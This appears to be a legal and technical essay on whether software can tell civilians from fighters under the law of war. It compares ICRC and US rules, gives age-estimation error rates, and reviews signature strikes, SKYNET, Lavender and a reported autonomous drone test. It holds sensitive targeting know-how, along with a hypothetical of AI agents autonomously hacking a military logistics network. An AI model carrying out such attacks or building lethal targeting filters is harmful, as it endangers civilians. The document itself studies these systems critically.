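The ICRC counts preparation as participation only if it is for a specific hostile act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts, even if the attack is a day away and nobody has chosen the target, but moving the same bombs to a storehouse for future use does not. Participation also includes the journeys to and from the act. The journey there begins when the person sets off to carry out a specific operation, and the journey back ends when he has separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and returning to other work.

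The end of a person's direct participation in hostilities is easier to film than the beginning. A camera that has followed a man all the way can record him putting his rifle in a barn and starting the milking. The beginning is harder to film because it depends on what he plans to do, and a man walking to an ambush may look exactly like a man walking to his sheep for the first kilometre.

After each act the civilian is protected again, which lawyers call the revolving door. The ICRC defends this as an integral part of the law, partly by arguing that even repeated participation does not make it possible to predict reliably what a civilian will do next. Machine learning may weaken that argument, since a model with months of data about a village might predict fairly well who will attack again. On the ICRC's reading, the prediction would still not change anyone's status, because a civilian loses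 protection for a specific act and not for being likely to commit another.

Others would keep such a person targetable between attacks. Krebsbach explains that under the American manual on the law of war, people engaged in a pattern of direct participation have no protection between attacks. The ICRC's guidance, written by Nils Melzer (2009), quotes in its notes a 2006 judgment of the Israeli High Court on civilians who join a terrorist organisation and commit a chain of hostile acts. The court treated their short rests between those acts as preparation for the next one.

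Suppose a farmer lays bombs every Monday and Thursday and hoes his field on Tuesday. Under the ICRC's approach, he is protected from attack on Tuesday unless laying bombs is his lasting role in an armed group. He would lose that protection under the American manual if his attacks formed a pattern, and under the Israeli court's ruling if he had joined an armed group and was only resting between attacks. Even a perfect recording of Tuesday would not show which of these rules to apply.

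### Continuous combat function and the American test

The ICRC uses continuous combat function, its test for membership of an armed group, to keep full-time fighters from regaining civilian protection between attacks. A member's function can be to prepare, command or carry out hostile acts. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can be a member before he commits any hostile act, so a classifier may have no such act to recognise. A former fighter who has moved away and resumed civilian life regains protection without having to announce that he has left the group.

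The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015, updated December 2016) takes a wider view of membership in an armed group. It puts the burden on a former fighter to show the opposing forces clearly that he has left, for instance by joining a reconciliation programme. It does not require members to have a combat function. Work for the group that resembles a regular army's support services may be enough to indicate membership. Other indications include travelling with the group in remote places and entering safe houses or training camps that are closed to outsiders. Surveillance can record some of these, though it is hard to tell from drone footage of a house whether outsiders may enter.

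For civilians who do not belong to a group, the manual replaces the ICRC's three tests with a longer list of considerations. These include how much harm the act does, how near it is to the fighting, its purpose, how much it contributes to the war effort, and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. These considerations can conflict, and the manual assigns them no weights. It agrees with the ICRC about firing at troops, planting bombs, relaying targeting information and delivering ammunition to the front. It goes further by including acts that effectively and substantially help an adversary to *sustain* combat operations. A developer could ask military lawyers to judge several thousand written cases and let a model infer the weights, but the model would reproduce those lawyers' habits.

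The strongest criticism of the ICRC's approach concerns bomb-makers. The ICRC regards assembling a bomb in a workshop as indirect participation and planting it as direct. The manual quotes the military lawyer Kenneth Watkin, who calls this division of a group activity artificial, and notes that in Iraq the most skilled bomb-builder in a cell might also train the others. Such a person may be more dangerous than anyone who plants his bombs. The American list includes assembling weapons close to the time or place of their use, which covers some bomb-makers but leaves "close" open to interpretation.

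The argument about support staff is less one-sided. Krebsbach describes the case of Al-Bihani, a cook for an armed group in Afghanistan, who relied on the ICRC's guidance to argue that he was effectively a civilian contractor. In 2010 an American judge called it "senseless" to allow force against the fighters but not against the armed people who enabled them to fight. The case was about his detention, not an attack on him, and he had carried a weapon as well as cooked. Melzer partly agrees with the judge, because he accepts that support staff who have firearms and orders to fight when needed are members of the group. The remaining disagreement is about people who only cook, drive or repair equipment.

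Suppose a developer knows what each of 100 people around a rebel camp does. Forty fight, ten build bombs for no particular attack, thirty only cook, drive or repair vehicles, and twenty are relatives who do no work for the group. On the ICRC's reading, 40 of them are members. On the American reading, as many as 80 could be. If American lawyers labelled all 80 as members, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the ICRC's labels would score 60 per cent against theirs, and adding sensors would not raise the score. The developer has to choose a reading before training begins, and an allied army that borrows the software needs to know which reading it uses.

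The wider reading treats the two sides more equally, but it also creates more opportunities for error. Krebsbach concedes that drivers who belong to an armed group and drivers who do not may both look like civilians, and may be extremely difficult to tell apart. He also reports that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt would count borderline conduct as direct participation, to encourage civilians to stay away from the fighting. Melzer replies that this would expose more civilians to mistaken attack. For machine learning, Melzer's argument is stronger, because labelling every unclear example "target" would train the software to treat uncertainty as a reason to attack. The presumption of protection that the Department of Defense adopted in 2023 helps when the facts are in doubt, but it does not settle whether repairing a rebel's truck counts as direct participation.

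### Targeting only people who aim or fire

An army could avoid much of this dispute by limiting what its software has to recognise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes that in wars without clear uniforms, a machine should check whether a person is armed and whether he is directing the weapon at friendly troops or protected people. It should treat everyone else as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of direct participation. According to the article, this rule is likely to lead to few attacks on people the law protects.

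This is the best case for learning direct participation from sensor data. Whether someone is armed and aiming is mostly visible in the image, so annotators can check their labels against it, and the ICRC and American lawyers agree that shooting at troops is direct participation. The rule also removes much of the difficulty with surrender and wounds. Someone who is still firing at troops is not hors de combat, and once he lowers the rifle he no longer matches the rule, so the machine should not fire. This protects him sooner than the law does, because the law would still allow an attack as he withdrew.

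Some protected people would still be armed and aiming, such as a shopkeeper defending himself against looters or a policeman pointing his gun at a robber. The machine also has to identify whom the person is aiming at. If it misjudges the direction of a rifle by five degrees, its estimate of where a bullet would land 200 metres away is off by about 17 metres, easily enough to confuse a soldier with a dog beside him. Waiting until the person fires provides better evidence but lets him shoot first. An army can accept that risk when he is aiming at an unmanned drone, but much less readily when he is aiming at its soldiers.

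Recognising the weapon is another source of error. The same article describes a hypothetical armed drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and would therefore kill three to five civilians in an enemy headquarters. Even small error rates matter when software examines many people many times. Suppose it wrongly detects an aimed rifle once in every 100,000 looks at an unarmed person. A drone that watches 50 people at ten frames a second takes 500 looks a second, so it will raise a false alarm about every three minutes. Requiring the rifle to appear in many consecutive frames would remove most of the random mistakes, but it would not help when an object keeps looking like a rifle, such as a length of pipe that a man carries on his shoulder all afternoon.

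The rule also misses many people who are taking a direct part, as the article admits. Lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone, suppliers and bomb-layers can do so without aiming a weapon. In an ambush by four riflemen, two lookouts, a man with a detonator and a driver, the machine would recognise at most the four riflemen, and only while they were aiming or firing. These misses are lawful, because the law does not require an army to attack everyone it may attack. But over time opponents would learn to rely more on bombs and phones, and commanders would press for a wider rule.

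### How well can software recognise violence from the air?

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) was an early attempt to recognise violent acts from a drone. Its Aerial Violent Individual dataset contains 2,000 images of 25 volunteers, aged 18 to 25, who acted out punching, kicking, stabbing, strangling and shooting. A small drone filmed them from heights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. The software found each person, located 14 points on the body and calculated the angles between the limbs. A classifier then used those angles to label the person's behaviour as one of the five violent acts or "neutral".

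Overall accuracy was 88.8 per cent. Kicking had the highest score, at 94 per cent, and shooting the lowest, at 82 per cent. Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores for shooting and strangling to the similarity of the two poses. Accuracy fell from 94.1 per cent with one violent person in the image to 84.0 per cent with five.

The classifier received only the angles of the limbs, so it would have given the same answer for a man aiming a rifle and a man holding a broom in exactly the same pose. Those angles were rough, because the software placed the wrists within five pixels of the correct position only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also divided the images of people at random between training and testing, so the same 25 volunteers almost certainly appeared in both, a weakness that Varga identified in the rescue-gesture experiment. More than half of the people in the images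 were doing nothing violent, but the published results omit the most important number for a weapon, which is how often the software classified those people as violent.

Software has since overcome some of these limits. FlyPose estimates body positions from up to five times the greatest height in the 2018 images. It does not classify acts, but it could replace the weakest step in the older system. A vision-language model could also take into account the object in a person's hands, the people around him and what happened a moment earlier. A useful test of either would be to film strangers from realistic distances, some carrying rifles and others carrying shovels, crutches or camera tripods, and report how often the software mistakes each harmless object for a weapon. Testing whether the software can also identify purpose would require including people who fire in self-defence, and the software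 would probably need footage of how the fight began.

### Participation that no camera can see

Some civilians take part in a war without any visible hostile act. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* considers the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking force whose Telegram channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. A volunteer might use a language model to help write a program that floods a Russian military system with traffic, then launch the attack from home. If the attack meets the tests of harm and nexus, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, even though a camera would only show him typing.

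Autonomous software can make a hacker's status unclear even to someone who knows everything he did. The paper describes a hypothetical hacker who tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics company, and then walks away. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the code and decide when to strike. The paper argues that this fails the one-step test because the decisions that produce the harm come after the human has stopped acting. It treats mines differently because the person who lays a mine has already fixed how it will behave. The hacker's act does not qualify as part of a coordinated operation either, since that route assumes other human participants. The ICRC's framework would therefore class him as an indirect participant, like a weapons researcher, which the paper considers contrary to the rule's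 purpose.

Lawyers could avoid this result by treating the launch as the hostile act, since the hacker chose the victim and intended the harm. That reading seems reasonable, but it would make him a lawful target only while he prepared and launched the attack, and protect him during the days when his software did the damage. The paper finds that the time limit also fails, because there is no continuing human conduct whose beginning and end anyone could track.

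The instruction he gave the agents would be the best evidence of what he did. The paper proposes a five-level scale for such instructions, from a complete plan of attack to a bare objective, and suggests that companies hosting AI agents record the level each time a customer launches an agent. It acknowledges that hackers of this kind would run the software on their own computers, where no company would keep a record.

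## How accurately can age be estimated, and what does age show?

Age leaves marks on the face and body that a camera can record. Developers can also measure errors in age estimation fairly well, because a reliable date of birth is better ground truth than an annotator's opinion about who is a civilian. It is much less clear what an attacker could learn from a correct age, because IHL does not make anyone a lawful target by age.

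### Children in the law of war

Article 43 sets no age limit in its definition of a combatant. A 17-year-old who joins his country's army is a combatant, while a 30-year-old farmer who has not joined any armed force is a civilian. "Military-aged male", an American military phrase for a man who looks old enough to fight, is not a legal category.

The law's age limits concern recruitment. AP I obliges states not to recruit children under 15 and to take all feasible measures to keep them from taking a direct part in hostilities. When states recruit 15- to 17-year-olds, they must try to take the oldest first. Additional Protocol II extends the limit of 15 to armed groups in internal wars, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to enlist children under 15 or use them to participate actively in hostilities. Under a 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights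 of the Child, states that have joined may not conscript anyone under 18 and must take all feasible measures to keep volunteers under 18 from taking a direct part in hostilities. Armed groups should not recruit or use anyone under 18 under that protocol.

These rules bind the people who recruit a child, but lawyers disagree about whether the opposing army may attack him. The ICRC considers that a child can lose protection from attack as an adult can, even if his recruitment was a crime. AP I partly supports this reading, because it grants special protection to children under 15 who are captured after fighting but does not grant them immunity while they fight. Immunity would also give commanders a reason to arm more children.

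The opposing argument is that a 12-year-old abducted by a rebel group is its victim and did not meaningfully choose to join. AP I also entitles children to "special respect", which some lawyers take to mean that soldiers must at least try to capture a child or drive him off before attacking him. The ICRC's view is probably right about a 13-year-old who is shooting at troops, since few people would deny that the troops may fire back. The opposing argument is stronger when the child is asleep in a camp, where the ICRC's membership test would allow an attack on him if his role in the group is to fight.

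### Sparing children and presuming that men are fighters

Age does not settle status, but an army could still use it in a filter that makes a weapon hold its fire, or wait for its operator's approval, whenever a person looks younger than 18. Like a detector for red crosses, the filter can only take people off the target list. It would sometimes spare a child soldier whom the army could lawfully attack, or a 22-year-old with a young face, but sparing them would not break the law.

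The other option is to presume that men of fighting age are fighters. Suppose a district of 10,000 people contains 100 fighters, 95 of them among its 2,000 men aged 18 to 45. A classifier that applied this presumption and recognised age and sex perfectly would mark all 2,000 men as targets, including 1,905 civilians. Knowing that a person is a man in this age group raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. More accurate recognition of age and sex could not raise it further, because the classifier in this example already makes no mistakes.

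The presumption is more reliable in a trench that nearly all civilians have left, but there the location provides most of the evidence. It also conflicts with Article 50(1), which presumes civilian status.

### How American forces used "military-aged male"

In February 2010 an American drone crew followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for several hours and passed on a count of the military-aged males aboard. Analysts watching the same video reported seeing children. According to a transcript that the Los Angeles Times published in 2011, crew members doubted those reports, and the term used in the conversation changed from "children" to "adolescents". Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The people aboard were civilians, and the dead and wounded included women and children. The crew's age estimates mattered because the crew was using age to judge whether the convoy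 was hostile.

The phrase has also affected how the dead are counted. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were not. In 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government considered every military-age male near a target to be a combatant.

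If the newspaper's account is right, the method would have hidden most mistakes about men. A strike that killed two fighters, five male shopkeepers and a woman would have gone into the records as seven combatants and one civilian. A classifier trained on those records would treat being a man as evidence of being a fighter.

### Error rates on good photographs

A filter that spares children needs an accurate estimate of age. NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs the main public test of facial age estimation. It tests developers' algorithms on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages it knows, and usually measures mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lowest mean absolute error on one set of visa photographs fell from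 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

The August 2025 update of their report covers 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24, mean error ranged from 1.9 years, for the best algorithm on American police mugshots, to 10.5 years, for the worst on visa photographs from Mexico. Age is easier to estimate in young children. An algorithm from the company Regula had a mean error of 0.9 years for 7-year-olds and 2.2 years for 16-year-olds. Software can therefore recognise a small child as a child quite reliably, but it is less reliable for the teenagers whom armed groups are more likely to send into battle.

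The average error can also be small when some individual errors are large. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore count how often software judges a young person to be 25 or older, the threshold used by shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. The table gives their results for three of the algorithms, on photographs from American immigration offices.

| Real age | Idemia (2nd version) | Cognitec | Viante.AI |
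|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 26.0% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 37.3% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 45.2% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 12.5% | 69.0% |

These figures average over boys and girls from six regions of birth, and the differences between groups are large. For 30 of the 33 algorithms, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys to pass for 25. Among 17-year-old boys, none of the East Europeans and about 4 per cent of the West Africans passed for 25 with Cognitec's algorithm. With an older algorithm from Neurotechnology, 6 per cent of the East Europeans and 84 per cent of the West Africans did. *FATE*, a set of slides on the evaluation (Hanaoka, 2025), gives mean errors from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Wrong birth dates might explain part of that gap, since many births in countries such as Ethiopia and Somalia go unregistered.

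Newer algorithms are reducing these differences. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC had mean errors of 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 years for West African women, the lowest of any entrant, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. The same outlet's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports further improvement among algorithms submitted by May.

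The regional figures still have an important gap for military use. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on a single algorithm, lists the countries in each region, including Ukraine, Russia, Afghanistan and Sudan, but none in the Middle East. An army could not look up how often the software would mistake a Syrian or Yemeni boy for a man. It should not assume that the average of the other regions applies, because those regions differ so much.

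The legal limit of 15 is harder to apply than the limit of 18. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites a finding by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer methods can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. A filter set at 18 avoids much of this difficulty.

### How high would the threshold have to be?

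A simple calculation shows why shops ask for proof of age even from customers who appear well over the legal limit. It makes the idealised assumptions that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the software does not tend to guess too high or too low. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, so a mean absolute error of 3 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8 years.

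The software classifies a 16-year-old as 18 or over when its estimate is at least 2 years too high. Two years is 0.53 standard deviations, and about 30 per cent of estimates are at least that much too high. A weapon that spared only people with an estimated age below 18 would therefore fail to spare nearly one in three 16-year-olds.

To cut this failure rate to 1 per cent, the army would have to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above 16, or just under 25. The filter would then also spare about 90 per cent of 20-year-olds and about half of 25-year-olds. If the mean error is 6 years, the failure rate at the original threshold rises from 30 to about 40 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent requires a threshold between 33 and 34. Many armed groups have few fighters older than that, so the filter would spare most of the people the army wanted to attack.

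| Mean absolute error | 16-year-olds judged 18 or over | Threshold that misses 1% of 16-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 30% | about 25 |
| 6 years | about 40% | about 33.5 |

Very large overestimates of age seem to be several times more common than a bell curve would predict. Cognitec's mean error on the immigration-office photographs was 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24. If errors of that size were normally distributed and unbiased, about 0.2 per cent of 16-year-olds would pass for 25, but Hanaoka and colleagues measured 1.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different ages and weight the regions differently. An army should set its threshold from errors measured on people like those it expects to meet, rather than from a bell curve.

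### What changes when the camera is on a drone

Most of the people in NIST's main photo sets faced the camera at close range, and most were photographed by an official in an office. Even small departures from those conditions can increase the error. NIST's border photographs come from cheap webcams, often with poor light or the head slightly turned. For people aged 18 to 24, the mean error of Cognitec's algorithm was 2.5 years on the office photographs and 3.1 on the border ones, while the error of Jumio's algorithm rose from 3.4 to 5.6. A few algorithms were more accurate on the border photographs.

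Those webcam pictures are still far more detailed than most drone video. They average 38 pixels between the pupils. An adult's pupils are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so each pixel covers less than 2 millimetres. The mugshots used to obtain some of the lowest error rates are sharper, with at least 120 pixels between the pupils. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quotes Yoti's chief executive as giving a mean error of 1.71 years on such mugshots for white men aged 18 to 30.

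To match even the border webcam, a drone with a 4K camera (3,840 pixels wide) would have to zoom in until its picture was little more than 6 metres across, and the person would have to look up. Ordinary detectors can find a person 96 pixels tall fairly well, but a person that size would have fewer than four pixels between the eyes. In Gorgon Stare's video of whole cities, both eyes would fit inside one pixel.

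Jamo (2025), in *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace*, tested two free programs on 1,000 photographs of film and television personalities at seven sizes. Mean errors were lowest at 224 by 224 pixels, at 10.8 and 7.5 years, and rose to 12.4 and 8.7 years at 64 by 64, perhaps because wrinkles and skin texture disappear from small images. The 6-year error in the worked example is therefore not especially pessimistic, at least for free software. The shrunken photographs were also easier to judge than drone images of the same size, because shrinking a good portrait does not add haze, movement or a steep angle.

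A longer video would not necessarily make the age estimate more accurate. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographed himself in the same pose almost every day for years. The first six algorithms all overestimated his age, typically by around five years. If a boy's appearance makes the software overestimate his age, its estimates will be too high in every frame. An earlier photograph with a known date helps more. Hanaoka's slides show one algorithm's mean error falling from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it was also given such a photograph, but an army will seldom have one of a stranger.

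When a drone's camera does not capture the face, software has to estimate age from height, build and the way a person walks. NIST's error rates do not apply to these cues because its evaluation covers only faces. Height easily separates a 6-year-old from an adult, but 16-year-old boys are on average only a few centimetres shorter than men, and men's heights vary by more than that. Poor nutrition can also make a teenager smaller. Thermal cameras probably make age harder to judge because they lose much of the fine skin detail. To find out how well these cues work together, researchers would need to film people of known age from the air and report how often the software mistakes teenagers for adults.

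### Border officials, X-rays and the British trial

People are not especially good at guessing age either. In *Age Estimation from Face Images* (2013), Han, Otto and Jain found that a program's estimates fell within five years of the true age more often than those of human volunteers. Software has improved considerably since then, so it can probably judge age from a clear photograph better than most soldiers can. But a soldier at a checkpoint can also ask a boy which school he goes to, or speak to his mother.

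Officials who decide asylum claims face a similar problem, because many applicants have no documents and children are treated differently from adults. *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* cites official statistics showing that 40 per cent of people assessed for age in Britain since 2010 were classed as adults. It is hard to measure how often the assessors were right, because without birth records nobody can say how many of those classed as adults were really 17.

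Doctors can estimate age by X-raying a hand and comparing its bones with pictures from children of known age, but some boys' hand bones have finished growing by 16 or 17, and after that the X-ray looks like a man's. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation using AI to support initial age decisions* confirms that the British government has stopped pursuing X-rays and scans. A targeting system could not use them on a person in the field. They might help a developer label training images of people without birth certificates, but this would add the doctors' errors to the software's.

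The British government has chosen facial age estimation instead. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes its contract with Cognitec, whose algorithm is among the better ones in NIST's tests. According to the immigration-law publisher EIN, the Home Office planned to test the software throughout 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027 to supplement officers' judgement. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border* reports that the British Association of Social Workers, whose members carry out the fuller assessments, warned of "major safeguarding mistakes".

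A leaked Home Office report partly supports that warning. According to *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, the tests relied mainly on high-quality images of people with documents. The few photographs from first encounters were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, and the report could not establish whether picture quality or the applicants' physical condition affected the estimates more. A teenager who has spent weeks in a trench, dirty and short of sleep, probably looks more like someone who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat than like a visa applicant.

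The British plan leaves the decision to an officer, and social workers can investigate a doubtful case over days or weeks. A drone crew can rarely refer one to anyone who could meet the person, so the closest it can come is to hold fire and keep watching.

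## What happened when people were targeted on patterns or by machine recognition?

Armies and intelligence agencies have killed people because of patterns in drone video or phone records. One drone maker says they have also killed people because a program on the drone found them. Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from leaks, journalists and wreckage. Error rates have become public for two programs that picked out people, the American SKYNET and the Israeli Lavender. Both worked mainly from surveillance records, so neither error rate measures how well a weapon can recognise people by camera.

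| Case | What the attackers had | What they were looking for | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature strikes, from 2008 | Drone video, intercepts, informants | Behaviour typical of militants | None |
| SKYNET, 2012 | Phone records | Al-Qaeda couriers | 0.18% of other phones flagged when half the couriers are missed |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Surveillance records | Members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad | About 10% of the people marked |
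| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | Cameras on the drones | Anything in a chosen area | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Camera on the drone | Objects such as propane tanks | None |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Drone video and intercepted radio, judged by people | A Taliban force | None (a single strike) |
| Kabul, 2021 | Drone video and intelligence reports, judged by people | A car carrying a bomb | None (a single strike) |

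### Signature strikes

In 2008 the CIA began attacking people in Pakistan without knowing who they were. These attacks became known as signature strikes because the agency looked for a "signature", a pattern of behaviour it considered typical of militants, such as gathering at a suspected training camp. Human analysts looked for these patterns using drone video, phone intercepts and informants, but a classifier trained on their decisions would learn the same signatures.

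The CIA has kept its criteria secret. In 2012 the New York Times reported that some State Department officials thought them too lax. The officials said that men loading fertiliser into a truck might be making a bomb, but they might also be farmers. As with the men digging beside the road, a sharper image would not show which they were.

In March 2011 American drones killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. Pakistani officials and local people said that most of them were civilians at a council of elders meeting to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials replied anonymously that some of the men had links to al-Qaeda and that all of them had behaved like militants. So for most of the dead, the evidence these officials offered was the same behaviour that had prompted the strike.

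Longer observation does not always help either. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the aid workers Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of civilians there, and the White House acknowledged that the strike had not targeted any identified person. The captors had presumably kept the hostages out of sight, so neither a person nor a program could have recognised them in the video.

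### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to automate this kind of search with SKYNET, a program that looked for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistani phone records. It used metadata, such as the time and place of a call, but not what people said. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* lists suspicious patterns such as changing phones often and receiving calls without making any. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the program scored 55 million phone users.

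The NSA's analysts had only seven known couriers, each represented by a phone number and a SIM card. They used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, and the phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. To test the method, the analysts held back each courier in turn, trained the program on the others, and compared the held-back courier's score with those of 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones.

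The leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* give the random forest a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when its threshold is low enough to catch half the couriers. At that threshold, it would also flag about 180 of the 100,000 random phones. To catch the same share of couriers, random guessing would flag 50,000, and a simpler method that compared each phone with the average courier flagged 20,000. The random forest had clearly found some pattern in the records of the seven couriers.

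Seven couriers are too few to show whether the program would find others. If it finds four of the seven, the share of all couriers it would find could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. All seven may also have been caught because they were careless, in which case the program would have learned to find careless couriers.

The analysts assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. Couriers are rare, so this probably made little difference. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group raised a more serious problem. If the analysts used the same phones for training and testing, he told the website Ars Technica, their estimate of how well the program worked was worthless. The program could simply have memorised those phones. Ball did not object to the technique itself, which he called a good algorithm, according to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing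 thousands of innocent people?*

The analysts also added phones from the agency's own intelligence reports to the training data, and the false alarm rate on the slides fell to 0.008 per cent. As another test, they counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a second copy of the slides, gives the average expected by chance as 0.64. A higher count shows that the program's scores partly matched the agency's existing suspicions, but not that those suspicions were right.

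The program probably wrongly flagged at least one person. A slide identifies a high-scoring phone as probably belonging to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who arranges such interviews contacts militants and travels to meet them, as a courier does, so phone records may not distinguish the two. Zaidan's published interviews would have explained the pattern, but the program used only phone records.

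Spyscape's *SKYNET* says that the program put Zaidan on a "kill list", but in 2018 an American judge dismissed his lawsuit because he had not plausibly shown that he was on one. SC Magazine doubts that SKYNET killed thousands of people. The slides describe an experiment in finding couriers, whom an intelligence agency may prefer to follow rather than kill. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so phone records have contributed to strikes, but there is no public evidence that SKYNET's scores have.

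### Lavender

The evidence that Lavender affected who died is much stronger, though it comes mainly from anonymous witnesses. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

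The program learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then looked for people who resembled them. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit described a system of this kind. The book suggests clues such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. In wartime, many people change both because their homes have been bombed.

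About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them did not belong to Hamas. SKYNET's lower figure of 0.18 per cent does not mean it was more accurate, because it is a share of the people who are not couriers, whereas the 10 per cent is a share of the people marked. Across 55 million phones, 0.18 per cent would be about 99,000 false alarms.

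The sample of 300 people was large enough that chance would typically move the result by no more than three or four percentage points. The result depends more on what the checkers counted as correct, which was membership of Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police, clerks and rescue workers. One officer said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. On the ICRC's reading, people without a continuous combat function are civilians, so the share of marked people whom the law protected from direct attack could have been well above 10 per cent. The officers also described people being mistaken for militants because they shared a militant's name or had received his old phone.

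A human approved each target, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the person was a man. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. This check would remove the two women but leave eight civilian men on the list. The officers said the army often struck marked men at home and, early in the war, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so wrongly marking one man could lead to the deaths of his whole family.

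The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The anonymous officers told journalists that the army had not vetted the lists thoroughly, which contradicts the official statement. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, wrongly attributes their admission to the army itself.

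In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli intelligence officer who led a data-science team described a tool that starts from known members of an armed group and searches for others like them. He said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021, and that intelligence officers made the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe the denial that the army had such software, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results in 2023.

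Later findings have not produced a better estimate of the error rate. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israel's digital targeting tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that, that May, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the named fighters made up 17 per cent. The army disputed the figures. The figures cover every kind of attack, include bystanders and leave out unidentified fighters, so they do not measure Lavender's accuracy, but they give strong reason to doubt that most of the dead were fighters.

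### The test near Bakhmut

The first report of a fully autonomous drone killing soldiers in Ukraine has a single source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He described a 2024 test to New Scientist, which published the story on 10 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

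Ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", cut their communications and searched for targets by themselves. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they killed at least two combatants. The drones sent back no video, so proof of who died would have to come from another source, such as a second drone or a site visit. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, which gives him a reason to describe them as effective.

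His account does not suggest that the software recognised soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) likewise describes drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". The program had to pick out people or vehicles from the ground around them, but whoever chose the area distinguished soldiers from civilians. That choice may have been reasonable on a stretch of front that civilians had left, but it would not have protected a soldier who was unconscious or had his hands up.

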